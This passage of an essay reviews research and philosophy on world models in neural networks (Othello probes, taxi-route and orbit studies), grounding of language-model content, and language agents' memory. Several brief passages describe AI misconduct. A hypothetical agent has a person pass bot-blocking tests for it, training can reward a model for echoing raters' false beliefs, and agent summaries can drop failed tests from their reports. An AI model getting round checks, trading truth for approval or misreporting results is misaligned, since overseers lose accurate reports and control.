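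They also switched off the neurons that detect one specific line of discs that makes a square legal. In 5.8% of the positions with that line, the square's probability fell to less than a hundredth of its original value, compared with 1.5% of positions where a different line made the same square legal. The neurons therefore do what their rules describe, but the small percentages suggest that the network usually has other ways of reaching the same answer. Nanda and colleagues had similarly found that, from about the middle of a game, the network sometimes has the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the whole board is correct.

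The network learns the rules imperfectly. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that it gives illegal moves more probability as a game goes on, reaching 7% in total by the 58th move. They also tried to detect illegal moves from how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Given one legal and one illegal move, they could identify the illegal one 68% of the time, or 75% after they broke the activations down into simpler components.

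Other results suggest that the board the rules produce is more orderly than the rules themselves. Linear probes need 192 separate directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built these out of a vector $\mathbf r_s$ for each square and a vector $\mathbf f_c$ for each label. A matrix $\mathbf B$, computed from the activations, combines them into a score for label $c$ on square $s$:

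$$\ell_{s,c}=\mathbf r_s^{\top}\mathbf B\,\mathbf f_c$$

This probe was 99% accurate with just over half as many adjustable numbers as the ordinary ones. When Lee and colleagues used it to change several discs at once, the network's predictions changed almost exactly as they should.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two versions of Othello at once. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Probes trained on standard Othello could alter the network's representation of the board in the variant nearly as effectively as probes trained on the variant itself. In another experiment, the rules stayed the same but half the games used scrambled names for the squares. The two sets of probe directions looked unrelated at first, but after the researchers rotated one to fit the other, their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random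 directions.

The shape of the internal board therefore comes from the rules of play, not from the names of the squares. But as with the robot's four tokens, structure allows more than one matching. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees turns every legal game into another legal game, so the rules alone cannot determine which corner is A1 and which is H8. The people who recorded the moves chose that when they named the squares.

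### Beliefs about a hidden process

In Othello the moves determine the board exactly. When the input leaves the state of the environment uncertain, the most a network can do is keep a probability for each possibility. Suppose a room is hot or cold, has a 90% chance of staying the same from one hour to the next, and has a thermometer that gives the right reading 80% of the time. If $b(s)$ is the present probability of state $s$, the ideal probability of each state $s'$ after the next reading $o$ is

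$$b'(s')\propto p(o\mid s')\sum_s b(s)\,p(s'\mid s)$$

One "hot" reading raises the probability of heat from 50% to 80%. A second hot reading would raise it to 92%, whereas a "cold" one would lower it to 42%. If the cold reading comes first and the hot one second, the probability is 58%, so it depends on the order of the readings as well as the number of each kind.

With three possible states, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For some processes, the points that an ideal observer passes through form a fractal. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers to predict the output of one such process, Mess3, without giving them its hidden states. According to Cao and colleagues, the transformers represented the ideal observer's probabilities linearly in their activations. Later work found that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer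 draws on earlier inputs, builds each point by adding a small correction for every previous symbol.

A linear probe can stretch, rotate or flatten a pattern but cannot create a fractal, so the fractal must already be in the activations. It is less clear how much calculation the fractal implies, because a simple sum of past symbols, with older ones counting for less, also traces one. That sum would be a suitable floor in Garg's sense. The linear readout also cannot show whether the network uses these probabilities, which would require an intervention.

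Even perfect probabilities of this kind can favour the wrong answer about the present. After a hot reading and then a cold one, the best state the evidence allows gives heat a probability of 42%, even if the room is hot.

Garg measured how closely a network can approach this ideal. He trained transformers to estimate an average effect from the results of several scientific studies, each with its own sampling error. To weigh the studies properly, a network had to infer how much the true effect varied between them, a quantity it was never given. An ideal method could explain 76% of the variation in this quantity, and a probe of the largest network explained 64%.

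Garg then tested the network on studies in which sampling error was much more important. The probe's score fell to 34%, but the ideal score also fell, to 40%, so the network was still capturing about 85% of what could be recovered from the data. Its estimates of the average effect nevertheless became much worse. In the original conditions its error had been within 3% of that of an ideal method that knew the hidden quantity, but now it was more than twice as large. The network may have kept tracking the hidden quantity but weighed the studies badly, which would be misuse in Baker and colleagues' sense.

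### A street map with impossible streets

A network can make almost perfect predictions while tracking very little. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that keeps no record of the board and chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

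When each column of a board can hold 1,000 discs, a single move rarely distinguishes one position from another. If a column holds 996 discs on one board and 990 on another, both boards allow four more discs there, and only the second allows a fifth. Vafa and colleagues proved that a network has recovered all the rules of its environment if its every next step is exactly right. A network that is nearly always right may still be far from recovering them.

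They therefore proposed two tests of what a model predicts further ahead. The first is whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The second is whether, after two sequences that lead to different states, the continuations it allows differ in the ways that distinguish those states. They applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Their map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

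The networks chose a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route, and probes could apparently read the taxi's current location. But the networks did badly on the new tests. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' directions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. According to MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, all the navigation networks failed when the researchers added detours.

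Networks trained on random choices formed more accurate models than those trained on sensible ones, perhaps because their training data included a wider variety of next steps. The same was true of networks trained on Othello. Li and colleagues had also trained a network on about 140,000 championship games, and its most probable move was illegal 5% of the time. Cao and colleagues report that this network, unlike the one trained on random games, may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. When Vafa's team replaced even a small share of this network's moves with other legal ones, most of the games it went on to produce were invalid.

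### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, changed the task instead of the route. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had never seen. Johannes Kepler could do as much from the geometry of ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the paths by a force that also applies to other problems:

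$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the sun and planet, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. The researchers trained the network a little further to predict the force on a planet. If it had learned Newton's physics, a few examples should have been enough. But its predictions were poor, and a program that searched for a formula behind them found a different nonsensical law for each set of solar systems.

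Some of this failure may be unavoidable. A light planet's mass, $m_2$, hardly affects its orbit, and the simulations left out the pull of planets on one another, so the network had almost no way to learn $m_2$ from the paths. But this does not explain errors in the force's direction, which is always towards the sun, or in how the force changes along a single orbit. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persists with a network the size of GPT-2 and 20 billion tokens of training data, and treats the reason as an open question.

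The orbit test is one case of a general method that Vafa and colleagues call an *inductive bias probe*. They give a network many small, made-up tasks in which the answer depends only on the state of the environment, and see how it extends each one to new inputs. If the answers are yes or no, they measure two probabilities:

$$P\bigl(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x')\mid \text{same state}\bigr),\qquad P\bigl(\hat m(x)\neq\hat m(x')\mid \text{different states}\bigr)$$

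where $\hat m(x)$ is the network's answer for input $x$ after learning one of the tasks. A network that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score on the first and zero on the second.

In Othello, the networks tended to group boards by which moves were legal next rather than by where the discs were. This is consistent with the earlier interventions. The network uses a record of the discs to work out legal moves, but it relies mainly on the legal moves themselves when it has to learn something new from a few examples. The information in a network's states can differ from the information it uses for its original task, and both can differ from what it builds on later.

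### Are world models and heuristics rivals?

Researchers often describe these results as a contest between "world models" and "bags of heuristics". In the Othello studies, "world model" means a record of the board's present state, whereas Richens and colleagues used it to mean an estimate of how the environment changes. The first sense concerns what the activations track, not how the network computes them, so a network that computes an accurate record of the present state with many local rules fits both descriptions.

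A collection of local rules can be complete on a board of fixed size. A move in Othello is legal if the new disc and another of the same colour enclose a line of the opponent's discs, and only about a thousand such lines fit on an 8-by-8 board. A network with a correct rule for each line would never make an illegal move. It would differ from a network with one general rule only in what it could learn from limited examples and in how it performed on a larger board.

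Leaving some lines out of training can show whether a network has learned one shared rule or a separate rule for each line. Suppose the training games never include one in which discs on D4, E4 and F4 are trapped between C4 and G4, but do include the same pattern in every other row. The network should then handle row 4 correctly only if it has learned a shared rule. Removing all the games with a particular opening is a weaker test, because the same lines turn up after other openings. Testing on boards that no legal game can reach has the same limitation, since each line may be familiar even though the whole board is not.

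Detours and new tasks are closer to the right kind of test, and networks have mostly failed them, but networks differ. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess program based on a neural network. They found that it represents good moves several turns ahead, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. This is evidence that Leela uses more than rules for reacting to the present board, which brings it nearer to a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense.

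Chawla and colleagues cite replications of the Othello findings in other types of network and similar results for chess. But the most careful experiments still use small networks and artificial worlds. Researchers know the true state of an Othello board at every move, and they rarely have that knowledge about the things described in a large language model's training text.

### When networks agree with one another

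*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024) compares networks with each other instead of with the world, by checking whether they treat the same inputs as similar. If two networks both give a dog and a wolf similar activations and a car very different ones, they are *aligned* on those inputs, even if one network's activations look nothing like the other's. Alignment increased as models became larger and better, including between image models and text models. Huh and colleagues proposed that the models are converging because they all approximate the same underlying reality.

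Fabian Gröger and colleagues replied in 2026 with what they called an "Aristotelian" view. Landau and Keren explain that Gröger's team proved that larger models have more opportunities to match by chance. Once the team corrected for this, much of the reported convergence disappeared, but the models still matched in local structure, such as which inputs are close to one another.

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, shows that how aligned two networks appear depends heavily on the measure used. On one standard measure, the alignment between two small language models fell from about 0.8 with random weights to about 0.01 after training, apparently because a few very large activations dominated the score. On a measure based on nearest neighbours, alignment rose from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30, which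 is more plausible.

He also tested whether one model could use another's states. For three pairs of models, he trained a translator between their activations, which identified the matching question among 20 candidates 45% to 50% of the time. But when he inserted the translated activations while the second model was writing, they steered its text towards the right question in only one pair, and in only 23% of that pair's trials. Alignment between two networks therefore does not guarantee that a state will have the same effect in both.

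Training on several tasks does seem to make networks' internal representations somewhat more alike. *Convergent World Representations* (2026) reports that different tasks gave networks distinct geometries, but that training each network on several tasks aligned these geometries, even when the networks shared no tasks. However, learning certain tasks involving new cities made those cities harder to fit into the existing representation, even in networks already trained on every task.

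Landau and Keren's main objection would hold even if alignment were perfect. Measures of alignment compare patterns of similarity, and the same pattern can fit many different contents. If one network's state could mean "dog" or "dog or horse in poor light", finding the same state in a second network does not help to decide between them. Agreement is also not evidence of accuracy if the networks share a source of error, just as two thermostats beside identical lamps would give the same wrong reading.

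One recommendation is to ask what particular activations contribute to a particular task and which later parts of the network use them. The Othello interventions come close to doing this because the task is clear and anyone can check the board.

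## How language models and agents built on them are tied to the world

The Othello network's only link to the game was a list of moves. A large language model learns from text on almost every subject, and its developers usually add other links, such as images, feedback on its answers, and tools like web search. These links differ in what causes the model's internal states and what can correct them.

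| Tie | What causes the internal state | What can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words that people wrote, often about things they or others had perceived | Other text that makes the wrong words less probable |
| Feedback in training | Scores for the model's own answers | A low score, if whoever gives it can detect the error |
| Images and other sensor data | Light or sound that reached a device | Another reading, or feedback on what the model does with the first |
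| Tools | The result that a program returns after the model acts | Another result, if it depends on the facts |

Training text and feedback change the model's weights, which usually stay fixed afterwards. If a town elects a new mayor a week after training ends, the weights will still favour the old mayor's name. A search result or a photograph can give the model current information, but only while it remains in the input or in a stored record.

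### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) made the best-known argument that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning. They defined form as the marks, sounds or bytes of a language, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it takes the place of one of the speakers. Bender and Koller thought its replies would fail when the remaining speaker asked about something like building a coconut catapult, because the octopus has no experience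 of coconuts or catapults.

That prediction has not held up well for language models. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that models often answer such questions plausibly, and they retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the substitution. But a good answer about catapults does not refute the claim about meaning, which concerns how the octopus's signals relate to coconuts.

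*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) replies more directly by showing that the vectors language models use for words can be mapped onto those that image models use, closely enough to find the right visual concept from the text alone. Text therefore preserves much of the structure of the visible world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the octopus argument is strongest if content comes only from causal or informational links, and such structure might be another source. However, the example of the robot with four tokens showed that a structure can fit several sets of things equally well, so something else has to determine which set it represents.

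Other philosophers reply that words already refer to things because of how people have used them. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give the example of Lucy, who had never heard of Peano until she read on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, since the proof was Gödel's. She can refer to Peano because she got the name from people who use it for him, and Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model can do the same.

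Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that borrowing a name requires an intention. They cite Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Intentions also settle which meaning an ambiguous word has. If Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying kind and says "a bat is stuck in the window", she has said something false, even if everyone else takes her to mean the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have no such intentions, so nothing settles what the models' words mean.

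Their case that models lack these intentions is weaker than their case that speakers need them. Their claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever kind it means holds only for the vector that enters the network, since later layers adjust it to the surrounding words. They also say that models learn only to predict tokens (words or pieces of words) from start to finish, but training on human preferences rewards whole answers for qualities such as accuracy. Neither point proves that models have intentions, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided over whether models understand language.

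### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside understanding and intentions. Their *vector grounding problem* is how the vectors inside a language model could be about things in the world, independently of how people interpret them. It updates Harnad's problem about symbols. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

- **Referential.** A representation connects to what it stands for, as "Paris" does to the city.
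- **Sensorimotor.** A word or concept connects to sensory or motor representations, such as "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick.
- **Relational.** A word connects to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
- **Communicative.** Speakers check that they have understood one another.
- **Epistemic.** An expression connects to stored information, such as a medical database.

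They argue that only the referential kind solves the problem. Connecting "dog" to a stored image of a dog, to other words or to entries in a database still leaves open what makes any of these about dogs. Speakers who reach a shared understanding already have meaningful words. This argument is a little unfair to Harnad, whose detectors were to receive input from real horses, but such input alone does not determine what a detector represents, as the disjunction problem showed.

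The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) takes two conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics. A system's internal states must have suitable causal and informational links to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model meets the first condition through the people who wrote its training text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have read or heard about it from others. A language model is connected to uranium in the same way, but unlike a person, it depends on other people's words for everything.

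For the second condition, they rely mainly on feedback. In one common method, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training adjusts the language model to score well. If the people value factual accuracy, the training preserves internal states that help produce true answers. Those states then have the function of tracking facts, so they can have content even when the model is wrong, and a false answer can count as a misrepresentation.

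Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough to tie a model to the world. Situations can be described in far more ways than there are situations, so a network can save capacity by tracking the situation instead of memorising sentences. Their main example is the Othello network, and they expect this to happen only in limited domains.

### Does feedback select for truth?

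Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that feedback gets its connection to the world from the people who give it. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, but a model that makes a false claim is penalized only if someone rates the claim poorly.

Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that the connection is indirect, since the same is true of what most people know about uranium. But the objection also raises a problem about which function the training establishes. Suppose raters know the right answers to 95 of 100 questions and all believe the same wrong answer to each of the other five. A model that always gives the true answer earns 95 rewards, while one that always gives the raters' answer earns 100. On Shea's test, a state represents the condition with which a stronger correlation would most improve success. The model's states therefore represent what raters believe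 rather than what is true.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that worries about the exact content of a state are misguided if theories of content are treated as scientific explanations. In this case, though, the choice of content determines whether five answers are errors. That choice matters less when the reward does not depend on anyone's opinion. If training runs the code a model writes and rewards the model when the output is right, it does not reward false beliefs about the code, except where the tests are incomplete.

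Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models can inherit reference from human language, but thinks reference involves more than a single link between a word and a thing. Using "Paris" competently involves telling the French city from the one in Texas, answering questions and accepting corrections. Rhee suggests that training turns traces of these practices into numerical relations within the model, which give it at most derivative reference.

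*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that it provides a standard for error that does not depend on a reader's interpretation. This is a modest result, and a simple device might meet the same conditions. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post for the Brains Blog, Wojciech Kryszak asked how a language model differs from an industrial controller, since people tune both until they work. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that having content requires a mind, so on their account the difference may be mainly in how much the states represent.

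### Grounding without a body

If a model's ties to the world depend on the right training history, adding a camera or a robot body does not necessarily help. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a system where a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot to carry out. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's movements gave the model's internal states no new functions. Newer systems learn from images, instructions and movements together. Training can then preserve an internal state because it helps a robot grasp a cup, which ties that state more directly to cups.

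They also imagine a recording of everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime, and a model that learns to predict the next moment of the recording. This model would learn links between words, sights and movements that a text-only model lacks. But like the text-only model, it would learn only from records of other people's interactions with the world. They accept that the recording would contain much more information about the world than text does.

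Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, extend the argument from content to intelligence. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, and grounding as whatever gives symbols consistent meanings tied to something outside the symbols. They then examined five established definitions of intelligence and concluded that an agent would satisfy all five if it had four abilities:

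- **Motivation.** The agent must rank some states above others, which they think requires grounding.
- **Prediction.** This does not require grounding, since language models predict text well from statistics alone.
- **Understanding causes.** The agent must act and observe the results in an environment with consistent rules, but that environment can be digital.
- **Learning from experience.** The agent needs grounded feedback to tell better states from worse ones, and programs already learn this way in games such as chess and Go.

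They illustrate the argument with a language model on a server that has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It can browse the internet, write programs, keep files as its memory and sell its work. A cooperative person transfers money and passes tests designed to block bots, but only on the agent's instructions.

The example makes it plausible that an agent without a body could do intelligent work. It is less convincing as evidence that such work could be done without any bodies at all, because the agent relies on a person who has one. Ma and Narayanan could change the example by replacing the person with software, in a world where banks allowed it. They concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first through embodiment, because a consistent simulated environment is so complex to create. They answer the objection that intelligence requires a feel for physical things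 by saying that an agent in a digital environment does not need one.

Ma and Narayanan's other claim, that intelligence requires grounding, is harder to defend. A program can rank chess positions by a score without its symbols meaning anything to it, so motivation in their sense may require only a source of feedback. If any such feedback counts as grounding, their claim is true but weak. If grounding requires more, they need to show that a system without it could not pursue goals. Cojocariu would also reject their claim about bodies. In his view, organisms achieve grounding by encountering things that matter to them, as a cat does when it tracks a mouse, and language only coordinates with this grounding. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that different definitions could lead to different conclusions.

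### How an agent's record goes wrong

A *language agent* is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and keeps a record of what happens from one step to the next. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) describes agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent writes its observations as sentences in a "memory stream". The language model scores the memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and makes a plan for the day. The agent stores the conclusions and plans in its memory too, where they can influence later decisions.

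An agent's record of its environment can become false even if the language model reasons perfectly from it. Suppose a programming agent reads a settings file and notes that "the time limit is 30 seconds". A colleague then changes the limit to 60. The note was accurate when the agent wrote it but is now false. If the agent had written "at 10:05 the limit was 30 seconds", the note would still be true, but a plan that relied on a 30-second limit would fail.

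A tool can also fail silently. If an agent tells a program to save a file and the disk is full, the program may still report that it has finished, and the agent will record that it saved the file. As with the thermostat beside the lamp, the problem is what the record depends on: the program's report, which would have been the same if the file had been saved.

Summaries introduce a third kind of error. An agent with a long history may compress it and shorten "all the tests passed except two" to "the tests passed". Once the agent discards the original record, later steps can build on the mistake, and each new note that repeats it looks like further support. If each summary has a 98% chance of preserving a particular fact and mistakes are never corrected, the fact has only a 67% chance of surviving 20 summaries.

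Tembine (2025), in *Causal Mirage Equilibrium in Agentic Machine Intelligence*, gives a mathematical account of records that reinforce themselves in this way. He defines a "mirage intensity" for each agent:

$$M=\frac{\text{reinforcement}\times\text{confidence}}{\text{alignment with the world}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Suppose reinforcement is 0.8 and confidence is 0.9. If alignment is 0.9, $M$ is about 0.8, and the agent counts as grounded. If alignment falls to 0.3 while the agent remains just as confident, $M$ rises to about 2.4, and the agent's states count as detached from the world.

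Tembine proves that, under certain assumptions, detached states can be stable while the agent remains fluent and consistent. He reports no experiments, so the proof does not show how often real agents get into such states. An agent could not calculate $M$ from its own record, because measuring alignment requires access to the facts.

These cases also make it harder to say which part of an agent has content. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it is the language model, a planning component, or the whole loop of model, memory and tools over time. If a note gives the limit as 60 seconds but an older message leads the model to act as though it were 30, the agent has two conflicting records. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may get their content from different histories and roles.

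### When repeated answers agree

One way to look for errors without checking the environment is to ask a model the same question several times. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the answers can differ. If they contradict one another, at least one must be wrong, but agreement doesn't show that they are right, because the model may repeat the same error.

Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. The first makes independent errors each time it answers. The second always gets the same 80% of the questions right and the rest wrong. The table shows what happens if someone asks each question five times.

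| | Independent errors | Same error every time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer is right | 94% | 80% |
| Answer is right when all five agree | 99.9% | 80% |

Asking the second model again adds no information. Real models presumably fall between the two, and where they fall can vary by subject. A widespread misconception in the training text, a mistake that raters share or an outdated note in memory would tend to push every answer the same way. Asking a different model helps only if its errors come from different sources.

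### Checking the environment again

An agent can restore contact with the facts by rereading a file before relying on it, opening a saved file to see whether it is there, running a program instead of predicting its output, or keeping original records to compare with its summaries. Each check takes time and computation, and may also require someone's attention.

Whether a check is worth its cost depends on how quickly the environment changes and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a file changes at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ times an hour, and the agent read it $t$ hours ago. If a check costs $c$ and acting on an outdated record costs $L$, the agent should check when

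$$L\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)>c$$

If the file changes once every ten hours on average and an error is 50 times as bad as having to check, the agent should reread the file if it last read it more than about 12 minutes ago. If an error is only twice as bad, the agent can wait almost seven hours. Like the vole deciding whether to trust a rustle, the agent needs to consider how bad an error would be as well as how likely it is.

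The file could still change between the check and the action. A tool can guard against this by refusing to overwrite a file that has changed since the agent last read it. A check can also miss a failure if it relies on the program being checked. If a program returns its own temporary copy of a file, reading the file back through that program will not reveal that the disk is full. A separate program that reads the disk directly would give better evidence. Some actions, such as sending an email to the wrong person, are hard to undo, so the agent has to check before it acts.

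### Stored sentences as beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the sentences in a language agent's memory may be beliefs and desires. One agent in Smallville started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and included their suggestions in its plans. On their account, the best candidate for a belief is a stored sentence with the same content, and the best candidate for a desire is a stored sentence saying that the agent desires something.

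Many theories of belief support this. On one common view, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. The party planner seems to have such dispositions. Dennett's view also supports the argument, because attributing a desire for a party to the planner explains a series of conversations that would otherwise have little in common. Other philosophers hold that beliefs and desires require internal representations with the right content and causal role, and the planner's stored sentences are obvious candidates.

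The sentences clearly have a causal role, since the program passes them to the language model when it makes a plan. What, if anything, they mean to the agent is more controversial. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument suggests that the words mean something only to people who read them. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account allows for content in the language model that processes the sentences, but it does not follow that each sentence means to the agent what it means in English.

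If language agents have desires, this may matter morally. On some theories of *wellbeing*, meaning what is good for someone for its own sake, a person's life goes better when they get what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that anything with wellbeing has a moral status that people must take into account. They think the possibility that language agents have wellbeing is serious enough to change how people treat them, though they do not claim to have proved it.

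Critics can accept the account of how the agent works and still doubt that it has beliefs and desires. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that belief partly involves dispositions to have conscious experiences, so an agent without consciousness would be at most a borderline believer. On the hedonic theory of desire, wanting something to be true means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, so an agent that cannot feel pleasure wants nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories do not tie belief or desire to consciousness. They argue that if intelligent aliens arrived, people could know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious.

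That reply is stronger for belief and desire than for moral status. An engineer could change "Valentine's Day party" to "chess tournament" in the agent's memory and see whether the invitations changed too. This would test whether the sentence guides what the agent does, but not whether it is bad for the agent if nobody comes.
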